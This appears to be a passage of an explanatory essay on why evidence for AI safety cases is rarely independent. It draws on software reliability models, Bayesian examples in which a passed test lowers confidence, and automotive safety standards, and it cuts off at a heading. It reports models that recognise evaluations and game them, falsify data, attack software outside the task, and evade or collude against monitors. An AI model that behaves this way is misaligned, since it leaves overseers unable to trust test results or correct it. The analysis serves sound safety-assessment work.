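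A conclusion can be correct even when the results supporting it depend on each other. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that passes traits between certain bacteria. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purification method, and that the samples might contain up to 5% undetectable protein. The conclusion was correct, but the critics were right that six results from one kind of sample are weaker evidence than six independent results.

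AI developers often use one model to grade many tests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the grader sometimes refused to assess an answer, mostly when the attack had succeeded. If they had counted these refusals as failed attacks, they would have understated the attacker's success by 7 to 9 percentage points for every safeguard except the strong classifier. A developer who used such a grader for both capability and propensity tests could conclude that a model was less skilled and better behaved than it was. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also cites evidence that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it.

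The line between shared evidence and a shared assumption is blurry, since "the grader is accurate" is itself an assumption. In practice, a problem can be treated as one of shared evidence if repeating the work with other data, tools and people would remove it. Such a repeat would expose a faulty grader, but not a model that recognises every test. Some shared assumptions are harmless. Stegenga and Menon point out that two microscopes may both rely on wave optics, which is so well established that relying on it does not undermine the microscopes' agreement.

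### Evidence that refutes another leg

A proof may support the claim that a program has no faults of a certain type. If testers then find such a fault, it refutes the claim, and only the testing leg remains. That leg may still be adequate. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that 6,635 successes and one failure still give 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Without the failure, 4,603 tests would be enough. According to Littlewood and Wright, however, a failure in testing would be unacceptable in the British nuclear industry, whatever the statistics.

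The effect goes mainly in one direction, because a single failure destroys a claim of perfection while thousands of successes cannot establish it.

The cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic are an AI example. The company ran the tests to measure hacking skill, which is evidence for or against inability, but the incidents were evidence against the models' alignment. Anthropic found three of the four in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The incidents did not refute the propensity leg, because Anthropic had claimed only that the expected harm was low. Even one such transcript would have refuted a claim that its models never break into real systems.

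When a reviewer reads a finished safety case, the planned tests are over and the doubts already reflect their results. Only later evidence, such as an incident during use, can still refute a leg.

### When two arguments count as independent

Bloomfield and Littlewood define independence between arguments by analogy with the reliability of machines. Two arguments are independent if the doubt that remains after combining them equals the product of the doubts each leaves alone. For example, if each of two independent arguments alone gives 90% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, together they give 99% confidence, because 10% of 10% is 1%.

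The definition needs care when both legs support the same claim, because each leg changes a belief the reviewer already holds. Stegenga and Menon instead call two pieces of evidence independent if one would give no information about the other to someone who already knew whether the claim was true. Each piece then multiplies the odds by its own factor. Suppose a reviewer starts at 80% confidence, or odds of 4 to 1, and either leg alone would raise this to 90%, or 9 to 1. Each leg multiplies the odds by 2.25, so both together raise them to about 20 to 1, or 95%. If the reviewer started at even odds and either leg alone would still raise confidence to 90%, both together would raise it to 98.8%. They would raise it to exactly 99% only if the reviewer started at 45%.

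This complication doesn't arise in the invented example, because each leg has its own intermediate claim. Multiplying the doubts there just means multiplying the probabilities of independent events.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think that real arguments are unlikely to be independent. Suppose engineers discover that their simulated demands did not resemble real use. This suggests that they do not understand the system well, so they should also be less sure that the formal specification captures what the system has to do. The two mistakes need not share a specific cause. Similarly, a developer surprised by a skill that its tests missed should probably be less confident in its predictions of the model's behaviour.

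Bloomfield and Littlewood show how dependence reduces the benefit of a second leg, using two legs based on statistics. Each leg has a 10% chance that its assumptions are false, and its evidence leaves 10% doubt even if they are true, so one leg alone gives 81% confidence. They cautiously suppose that two valid legs are no better than one, so a second leg can raise confidence to at most 90%. With both legs, confidence is 89.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent, 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both are false, and 81% if they are always false together.

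### The correlation formula

A correlation can describe cases between independence and complete overlap. For two legs with doubts p and q, and a correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) between their errors,

joint doubt = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The product pq is the joint doubt under independence, and the rest of the formula corrects for dependence. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the same formula for two safeguards that receive the same prompt, with failure rates in place of doubts.

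When the doubts are small, even a weak correlation has a large effect. If both doubts are 1% and independent, the joint doubt is 0.01%. A correlation of ρ = 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.0099, or 0.099%, which raises the joint doubt to 0.109%, about eleven times the independent value.

The highest possible correlation depends on the doubts. Two legs cannot be wrong together more often than the less doubtful one is wrong at all, so with doubts of 5% and 10% the joint doubt is at most 5%. Putting this into the formula gives

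ρ = (0.05 − 0.005) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.69.

Even if every error in the 5% leg coincides with an error in the 10% leg, the 10% leg is still wrong alone in another 5% of cases, so the two legs' errors cannot have a correlation of 1. This rule is mathematical and appears in unrelated fields. *motifDiverge* (2014), a paper on gene regulation, notes that events with different probabilities cannot be perfectly correlated, and *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves the exact limits on correlation.

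For the three pairs of legs in the invented example, the formula gives the following values.

| Pair of legs | Joint doubt if independent | Joint doubt if ρ = 0.1 | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability (10%) and safeguard (5%) | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.69 |
| Inability (10%) and propensity (20%) | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.67 |
| Safeguard (5%) and propensity (20%) | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.46 |

The range of possible negative correlations is even narrower. For the inability and safeguard legs, the correlation cannot go below about −0.08, at which point the two legs are never wrong together.

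The correlation can also be near zero when every prompt that defeats one system defeats the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried 800 attack prompts on the strong classifier and on the unprotected model. Harmful answers got past the classifier on 1.4% of the prompts, while the unprotected model gave them on 73.5%. Every prompt that beat the classifier also beat the unprotected model, yet the correlation between the results was only 0.071, the highest value those two rates allow. Two of the weaker safeguards had a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts.

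With three legs, the correlations between pairs do not determine the joint doubt. If all three pairs in the invented example had a correlation of zero, the probability that all three legs are wrong could be anywhere from zero to 0.5%. It is 0.1% only if the legs are fully independent.

### Why separately written programs fail together

A correlation also doesn't show where the dependence comes from. One influential explanation comes from software, where engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams each write their own version. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that these versions can be expected to fail together even if the teams work independently.

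Their model starts with the inputs that a program has to handle. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. This is the difficulty of the input. Two separate teams are like two random draws from that population of programs, so the probability that both programs fail on a given input is θ(x)². The average over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, is

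P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The square of the mean is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The programs therefore fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, the failure of one program is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other more likely to fail too.

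Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Each coin lands on tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands on tails half the time, but both land on tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles the same 99% of demands correctly, and the remaining demands have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. An average program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on about 0.0034% of demands, but in the model they both fail on 0.37%, which is 110 times as many. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing on the same demand.

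Redundancy still helps when failures are dependent, but less than it would if they were independent. Eckhardt and Lee work through a hypothetical system in which the majority of several programs decides. With five programs, the system fails about a hundred times less often than a single program. If failures were independent, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. To bring the failure probability below one in a billion, the system needs seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough under independence. Experiments with human programmers, and more recently with language models, have also found more joint failures than would be expected under independence.

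Difficulty explains much of the overlap between AI safeguards too. When Alotaibi and Ahmed took into account how easily the unprotected model answered each harmful request, the average correlation between the six weaker safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider teams that deliberately use different methods, for example different programming languages or ways of testing. An input then has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and

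P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose there are two equally common types of input. Programs written with method A have a 10% chance of failing on the first type and never fail on the second, and the reverse is true for method B. Any program then fails on 5% of inputs. Two programs from method A fail together on 0.5% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A program from A and one from B never fail together.

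Littlewood and colleagues suspect that negative covariance may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", because nobody can currently justify assuming it for a real system. A rather contrived experiment did produce it, but the researchers needed dozens of programs to show it, and a real project has only a few. Even if the covariance is positive, mixing two comparable methods still gives fewer joint failures on average than using one of them twice.

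Using different methods can still be a bad choice if one of them is much less reliable. It can also cause organisational problems. Airbus used different methods for the A320's flight control software, but Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps prevent mistakes in the requirements.

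The same equation applies to safety arguments if we replace inputs with possible facts about the model. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model in the invented example recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. If it does, the reviewer thinks the inability leg has an 80% chance of being wrong and the propensity leg a 90% chance. If it doesn't, the chances are about 6% and 16%. Overall, the legs still have a 10% and a 20% chance of being wrong. But even if nothing else connects them, the chance that both are wrong is 4.6%, instead of the 2% it would be if they were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21.

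### Could AI legs have opposite weaknesses?

A developer would need legs that fail in opposite circumstances to do better than independence, so that whatever undermines one leg makes another more reliable. Bloomfield and Littlewood see some reason to be more optimistic about finding such legs for arguments than for software, since people may understand the weaknesses of an argument better than the weaknesses of a design.

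*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* offers a possible pair in debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the two systems collude. In representation engineering, developers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't threaten this method, but a model that became deceptive early in training might be able to trick it. With either method, a model might respond well during training and still behave dangerously in new situations. The comparison is theoretical. Both methods concern the model's dispositions, so they would strengthen the propensity leg rather than link it to the others.

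The paper uses the term "safety tax" for the loss of performance or other sacrifice that safety requires. Of the seven techniques it compares, the two with the fewest weaknesses have the highest tax. These are an AI system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, and a training method in which a person has to break tasks into simpler parts.

Opposite weaknesses are harder to find across the inability, safeguard and propensity legs, because a mistake about the model's skills tends to weaken the other two legs as well. Independence is a more realistic aim. The developer could assume in the safeguard leg that the model is highly skilled, wants to escape and recognises tests. Learning that the inability leg was wrong would then barely affect the safeguard leg.

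Bloomfield and Littlewood expect such a design to require more evidence, because a leg that assumes less needs stronger evidence to reach the same confidence. The red team would have to attack as skilfully as a model that had hidden its abilities. The developer might also have to isolate the server more strictly, which could make the programming agent less useful.

Redesigning the safeguard leg may still be worthwhile even if the new leg looks weaker on its own. Suppose the inability leg has a 10% chance of being wrong. The original safeguard leg has a 5% chance of being wrong overall, but a 30% chance if the inability leg is wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. If the redesigned leg has a 12% chance of being wrong whatever the model's skills, the chance that both are wrong is only 1.2%. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that, in software, two inferior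 methods can form a better pair than the two best ones.

A cheaper option would be to use another company's model as the monitor, but it may make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and finds that models that produce answers in similar ways tend to fail on the same inputs, whoever made them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as their capabilities grow. A developer who used a competitor's model would still have to test whether it missed the same things as the developer's own.

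## When a second supporting argument lowers confidence

Dependence usually means that a second leg adds less than it seems to. But in their probability model of a two-legged argument, Littlewood and Wright unexpectedly found cases where each leg alone raises confidence in the claim, yet adding one to the other lowers it.

### A testing leg and a proof leg

The claim is that a piece of safety software fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. For the testing leg, engineers run thousands of simulated demands and see no failures. For the proof leg, they prove that the program meets its specification. The proof relies on the specification being right, and the tests rely on the "oracle", the person, document or program that decides whether an output was correct.

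Littlewood and Wright connect these in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which the probability of each fact depends on the facts that point to it. We would expect the oracle to be wrong more often when the specification is wrong, since the same misunderstanding could cause both errors. A wrong specification also makes engineers more likely to build a bad system. The test result depends on the system and the oracle, and the proof result depends on the system and the specification.

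The model is deliberately pessimistic about mistakes. If the oracle is wrong, the system passes every test, however bad it is. If the specification is wrong, the system always passes the proof. If the specification is correct, a perfect system usually passes the proof and an imperfect one rarely does. The model represents a particular expert's beliefs as twelve numbers, and a formula uses them to calculate the doubt that remains when both legs succeed.

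### The ordinary case

In one of the paper's examples, the expert gives the specification a 65% chance of being correct and the oracle a 50% chance. A passed proof alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, as do 4,602 tests without a failure. Together they leave 4.5%, more than the 1.4% that multiplying 12% by 12% would give.

This example favors the second leg more than it appears to. The paper gives the covariance between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle as 0.075, but the probabilities it lists give −0.075. The expert thinks the oracle has a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong, and only a 38% chance if the specification is right. Each leg therefore tends to hold where the other fails, which is the opposite of what one would expect. If the two errors were unrelated, the same formula would give a combined doubt of 6.9%. With a covariance of +0.075,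 it would give 9.1%.

Another of the paper's examples does have a positive covariance. The specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 70% chance that both are. The proof alone leaves 12% doubt and testing alone leaves 7.4%. Together they leave 6.2%, so the proof adds little to the tests.

### The surprising case

With a different set of beliefs, adding the proof to the tests lowers confidence by about three percentage points.

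| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Doubt about the specification |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Passed proof | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

An expert who has seen only the tests has a doubt of about 0.04%. When the proof also succeeds, that doubt rises to 3.3%, almost ninety times as much.

Littlewood and Wright explain such results by "rival explanations". A long run of good results may mean that the system is good or that the checks cannot detect failures. Their clearest example has only a testing leg. The expert starts 99.6% confident in the claim but expects even a good system to fail about once in 2,500 demands, so 17,921 tests should produce about seven failures. They produce none. That outcome has a probability below 1% if the oracle works and 100% if it cannot detect failures, so the expert's doubt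 about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because this expert believes that the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, doubt about the specification also rises, from 0.4% to 33%, and confidence in the claim falls to 66.8%.

In the two-legged case, this effect comes mainly from the proof. A passed proof raises doubt about the specification about a hundredfold. The expert believes that fewer than 1% of systems built from a correct specification are perfect, so the probability of a passed proof is only about 0.85% if the specification is correct. A pass is certain if the specification is wrong, and so about 118 times as likely. Littlewood and Wright emphasise that the tests also cast doubt on the oracle and through it on the specification, but the table shows that the tests raise doubt about the specification only slightly.

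The proof still raises confidence when it is the only leg, because most of the expert's initial 20% doubt concerns faulty systems built from a correct specification, and the proof rules out nearly all of them. But the tests rule out the same systems, and after that the proof does little except raise doubt about the specification. The tests can't offset that doubt, because the expert thinks the oracle is also wrong in about 96% of the cases where the specification is wrong.

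### A smaller example

The same effect appears in an example with only three kinds of system. Of 1,000 systems that a reviewer might face, 800 are safe, 180 are openly unsafe, and 20 are unsafe but able to game tests. Safe systems and gaming systems always pass test 1, and openly unsafe ones never do. Safe systems pass test 2 half the time, openly unsafe ones a tenth of the time, and gaming ones always. Within each kind of system, passing one test does not affect the chance of passing the other.

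| Result | Safe | Openly unsafe | Unsafe, games tests | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 800 | 180 | 20 | 80.0% |
| Passes test 1 | 800 | 0 | 20 | 97.6% |
| Passes test 2 | 400 | 18 | 20 | 91.3% |
| Passes both | 400 | 0 | 20 | 95.2% |

Each test supports safety on its own. Passing test 2 alone raises confidence in safety from 80% to 91.3%, because the test filters out most of the openly unsafe systems. After test 1, however, the only unsafe systems left are the ones that game tests, and they are twice as likely as safe ones to pass test 2. Passing test 2 therefore lowers the odds of safety from 40:1 to 20:1.

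In general, a new result E multiplies the odds of safety by

P(E | safe, earlier results) / P(E | unsafe, earlier results).

Confidence falls when this ratio is below one. For test 2, the ratio is about 2.6 (0.5/0.19) if it comes first, but 0.5 (0.5/1) if it comes after test 1. The ratio changes because the result of test 1 affects which unsafe systems are still possible, and therefore what the result of test 2 implies.

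The final confidence is 95.2% in either order, but only a reviewer who sees test 1 first notices a drop. A reviewer who sees test 2 first watches confidence rise from 80% to 91.3% and then to 95.2%, and has no reason to suspect a problem.

In this example, a system that passes test 1 and then fails test 2 is certainly safe, because every gaming system would have passed test 2. This reflects a general rule of probability that if passing a test would lower confidence, failing it must raise confidence. A reviewer who suspects that a perfect score is a bad sign can check this by explaining why a few failures would have been reassuring. If it seems absurd for failures on that test to be reassuring, the perfect score is at worst uninformative.

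The 97.6% was an average over systems that would pass test 2 and systems that would fail it, so 95.2% is the better estimate for a system that passed. The drop is therefore not a reason to skip test 2 or withhold its result.

### Evaluation awareness as a rival explanation

For AI models, the rival explanation of good behaviour is that the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for strategic deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates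 of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In the formula, this corresponds to a ratio close to one.

OpenAI takes a similar view of tests in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. It writes that such tests can be treated like contaminated ones, meaning tests the model had already seen in training.

A good result with a ratio near one is almost no evidence of safety, but it lowers confidence only if a deceptive model is more likely than a safe one to produce it. That depends on how often a safe model would make a mistake. OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target in a set of very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. A safe model would almost always leave the target alone, so Astra's clean record can't count against it, even if a model that knew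 it was being tested would have produced the same record.

In ordinary office work, by contrast, even a well-meaning agent sometimes oversteps. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If there had been no flags in so many tasks, safety alone would have been a less likely explanation. The monitor might have missed misbehaviour, or the model might have recognised that the tasks were simulated.

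OpenAI also checked whether awareness of being evaluated could explain the improvement. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. In tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that awareness expressed in the reasoning did not cause the difference, but it can't rule out awareness that doesn't appear there. That possibility matters because Anthropic reported in June that its model Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated without always saying so.

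Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 also did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures while voicing awareness of evaluations significantly more often than earlier models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported alignment scores similar to those of GPT-6 Astra but more signs of awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. His conclusion holds if awareness changes behaviour, but it is hard to find out how often it does. OpenAI has another model look for cases where reasoning about oversight seems to come before good behaviour, but acknowledges that this model's judgement does not establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

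Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 omits most results from three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative of real situations.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make bad results less informative. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges, where it sometimes attacked outside software projects that were not part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified the details that gave it away. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is fake,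 the attacks are weaker evidence of danger. The institute does not know whether this is so, and points out that other developers' models have wrongly called real systems simulated before attacking them.

One remedy is evidence that a test-aware model could not produce so easily. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have made it less so. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would probably have been caught misbehaving in that time. Public use is weaker evidence against a model that waits for a rare opportunity,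 which might not have come up yet.

### Does more varied evidence confirm more?

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem through the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Some thought they could prove the thesis from probability theory, but in 2002 Bovens and Hartmann built a model in which it sometimes fails.

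In their model, a source may be unreliable, in which case it gives positive reports at random. In the simplest version, each report is directly about the hypothesis. If a source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports "yes" 10% of the time, then two positive reports from two such sources multiply the odds of the hypothesis by about 4.5, while two from the same source multiply them by about 12. An unreliable source would seldom report "yes" twice, so getting two positive reports from one source suggests that it is reliable.

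Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find this picture of unreliability odd. If two reports share a fault, the fault should push both in the same direction. A blind oracle, for example, passes everything. Claveau had therefore assumed in 2013 that an unreliable source is always biased towards "yes" or always biased towards "no". In his model, the thesis failed only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, so it still held for reasonably trustworthy sources.

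The rescue fails in Claveau and Grenier's richer model, where each report concerns a consequence of the hypothesis that may be absent even if the hypothesis is true. Evidence can vary by coming from sources with separate faults or by concerning different consequences. Using sources with separate faults always strengthens support for the hypothesis, but testing different consequences can weaken it, even when the sources are probably reliable.

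Suppose a disease causes each of two rare symptoms in 10% of patients, and each symptom also occurs in 1% of healthy people. A laboratory that tests for them is 90% likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, it is equally likely to report everything positive or everything negative. One positive report multiplies the odds of disease by 2.4. The effect of two positive reports depends on whether they come from the same laboratory.

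| | Both reports on the same symptom | One report on each symptom |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Two laboratories with separate faults | 8.0 | 5.6 |

When the same laboratory also reports the second symptom, the odds multiplier drops from 2.4 to 1.2. For someone who started at even odds, confidence in the disease rises from 50% to 70% after the first report and falls to 54% after the second. Having both symptoms is so unusual, even among people with the disease, that a laboratory that always says "yes" becomes the better explanation for the two reports. If a different laboratory reports the second symptom, confidence doesn't fall. The closest equivalent in AI testing would be adding a new kind of test but keeping the grader that marked the old ones.

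Stegenga and Menon show that the drop can't occur if each piece of evidence supports the hypothesis and the two are independent both when it is true and when it is false. Using different materials, methods or theories doesn't guarantee this independence. The two tests in the three-state example could come from different companies and use different techniques and still violate the condition. Among unsafe systems, 10% pass test 1 and 19% pass test 2, so if the tests were independent, about 2% would pass both. In fact 10% do, because the systems that pass test 1 are exactly those that can game test 2.

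Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. For safety cases, their results suggest that separating the sources of error is a safer use of a limited budget than widening the range of things tested.

### How seriously to take the result

A reader could object that nobody holds the beliefs in Littlewood and Wright's surprising case. The expert is 99.97% sure of the specification, yet expects the system to fail on about 80% of demands if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright found the example with a numerical search and say that some of its values seem unrealistic. They take no position on whether experts assessing real systems would ever hold such beliefs.

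The effect can also occur with unremarkable numbers. In the example with 80% confidence in both the specification and the oracle, the proof helped slightly, but it helps less if the expert thinks the two are more closely related. By the same formula, the proof stops helping at a correlation of about 0.63. If the specification and the oracle are always right or wrong together, testing alone leaves 8.8% doubt, and adding the passed proof increases it to 10.4%. Each leg still reduces doubt on its own, from a starting point of about 21%. Littlewood and Wright wonder whether such strong dependence is plausible. It could be, if the testers judge every output by the specification that the proof also uses.

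A more damaging objection is to the assumption that a system always passes a proof against a wrong specification. In the surprising case, programmers satisfy a correct specification less than 1% of the time and a wrong one every time, and it is hard to see why they would be so much better at following a wrong one. Littlewood and Wright made the assumption to be cautious, and suspect that it exaggerates some of their counterintuitive results. The effect would remain even if systems passed against a wrong specification only 10% of the time, because a passed proof would still be about twelve times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one. But if programmers followed both kinds of specification equally well, a passed proof would not affect doubt about the specification.

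This objection is weaker for AI. A specification isn't wrong in order to get a program through a proof, but a deceptive model may try to pass its tests, and a safe model may fail some by mistake. The asymmetry that looks artificial in the software example is therefore expected when a model games its evaluations.

Littlewood and Wright found no example in their model in which successful tests lowered confidence after a successful proof, and they conjecture that none exists. In the closest case they found, the proof alone gave 67.02% confidence, the tests alone gave 70.8%, and the two together gave 67.03%. When the claim is that the system is perfect, they proved that failure-free tests never lower confidence, with or without a proof. A perfect system is certain to pass every test, so no rival explanation can make that result more likely. The guarantee does not extend to the proof leg, because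 even a perfect system may fail the proof in the model.

The same reasoning applies to any evidence that a safe system is certain to produce. In the three-state example, a pass on test 1 can never lower confidence, whatever evidence came before it, because safe systems always pass that test.

### What a reviewer should look for

A second result lowers confidence when it would be more likely from a deceptive or badly tested system than from a safe one. To check for this, a reviewer needs two estimates. The first is how often a safe model would do as well as this one did, which depends on how difficult the tests are and how often the grader raises false alarms. The second is how often an unsafe model would do as well, counting only unsafe models that could also have produced the earlier evidence. Tests in which developers instruct a model to evade oversight help with the second estimate, though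 they measure whether the model can evade oversight, not whether it would do so without being instructed to.

In the invented example, adding the propensity leg can't by itself raise the joint doubt, because the probability that all three legs are wrong can't exceed the probability that the first two are. But the evidence for the new leg can make the old ones more doubtful. The same reviewer as before sees a 5% chance that the model recognises tests. If it does, the inability leg is 80% likely to be wrong instead of 6%, and the propensity leg is 90% likely to be wrong instead of 16%.

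The developer then reports a flawless record in thousands of propensity tests. If a model that recognises tests is nearly five times as likely to produce such a record as one that doesn't, the chance that this model recognises them rises from 5% to 20%. This raises the doubt about the inability leg from 10% to 21%. Even if the other figures stay the same, the chance that both legs are wrong is now about 15%, which is more than the reviewer's 10% doubt when the inability leg stood alone. A developer who multiplied the original doubts would report 2%.

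## Finding common causes: what car safety standards offer

In the invented example, the possibility that the model recognises tests more than doubles the chance that the inability and propensity arguments are both wrong. A reviewer has to think of a shared cause like this before allowing for it. Carmakers have a written procedure for finding shared causes, because they often want to replace one very reliable part with two cheaper ones and then have to show that the two won't fail together.

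The procedure is part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Functional safety concerns hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Part 9 covers both how to split safety requirements and how to analyse dependent failures. ISO adapted the series from IEC 61508, an older standard for industrial safety systems. The 2018 edition added guidance on dependent failures, and ISO has since listed it for revision.

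### Integrity levels and permitted splits

Engineers first rate each hazard on three scales: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Milder hazards are labeled QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary quality control. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) reproduces the standard's table, in which the worst rating on all three scales gives D and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one.

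*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system. If the system turns the wheel violently, the driver can't hold the car in its lane, so the hazard gets level D. If the car drifts out gently, the driver can probably correct it, and QM is usually enough.

The level determines how strictly engineers have to work. The tables in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each level, and engineers have to justify using any method not listed. Strict work is expensive, so the standard allows "decomposition", in which two redundant elements share a requirement and each may have a lower level. Mohan lists the permitted combinations of levels.

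| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

Engineers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) means level B work on half of a level D requirement. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a requirement can be split only if each element can satisfy the original requirement by itself and the two elements are sufficiently independent. If they are not sufficiently independent, both keep the original level (*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019).

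If we count QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the levels in each split add up to the original level. Levels would also add up this way if each step up reduced the probability of failure by the same factor and the elements failed independently, because multiplying probabilities means adding their exponents. But Favaro and Piovesan stress in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (2011) that decomposition is qualitative and deals mainly with systematic faults, such as design mistakes. Assigning lower levels to the two elements therefore depends on the engineers' judgement that they are independent.

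### Dependent failure analysis

Engineers support that judgement with a dependent failure analysis. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* lists two types of dependent failure. In a common cause failure, one event disables two elements, as when a power cut stops two processors. In a cascading failure, one element fails and causes another to fail, as when a faulty program overwrites another program's memory.

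Cascading failures and common cause failures require different measures. A barrier between two programs can prevent cascading failures, which gives what the standard calls "freedom from interference". According to Embitel's *How important is dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262*, freedom from interference does not cover common cause failures. For example, losing a shared power supply stops both programs even if neither can access the other's memory.

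The analysis begins with the pairs of elements whose independence the design relies on. For each pair, the engineers go through a checklist of possible triggers, or "initiators". Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, from an open-source software project for vehicles, has 35 of them in five groups:

- shared resources, such as an operating system or a library
- communication between the elements, such as lost or corrupted messages
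- shared inputs, such as the same configuration data
- unintended effects, such as one program using up all the memory
- development causes, such as the same tools or the same staff.

A shared library counts as a common cause only if both the function and its safety mechanism use it. The checklist's development entries include "same social-cultural context" because people with similar backgrounds may make the same mistake. Every entry in the checklist's priority column is "medium", so engineers have to decide for themselves what matters most.

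They then judge whether each trigger is plausible in their design and give a reason for any they dismiss. For each plausible trigger, they add a measure and need evidence that it works. If the measure is a second power supply, the evidence could be a circuit diagram and a test in which someone cuts the first supply and checks that the other element keeps running.

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, distinguishes two attributes of a common cause failure, the root cause and the coupling factor. Separating them helps engineers find measures against such failures. If moisture corrodes two sensors in the same box, the moisture is the root cause and the shared box is the coupling factor. Engineers could address the root cause by sealing the box, or the coupling factor by moving one sensor to another box.

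### A motor that must not start at speed

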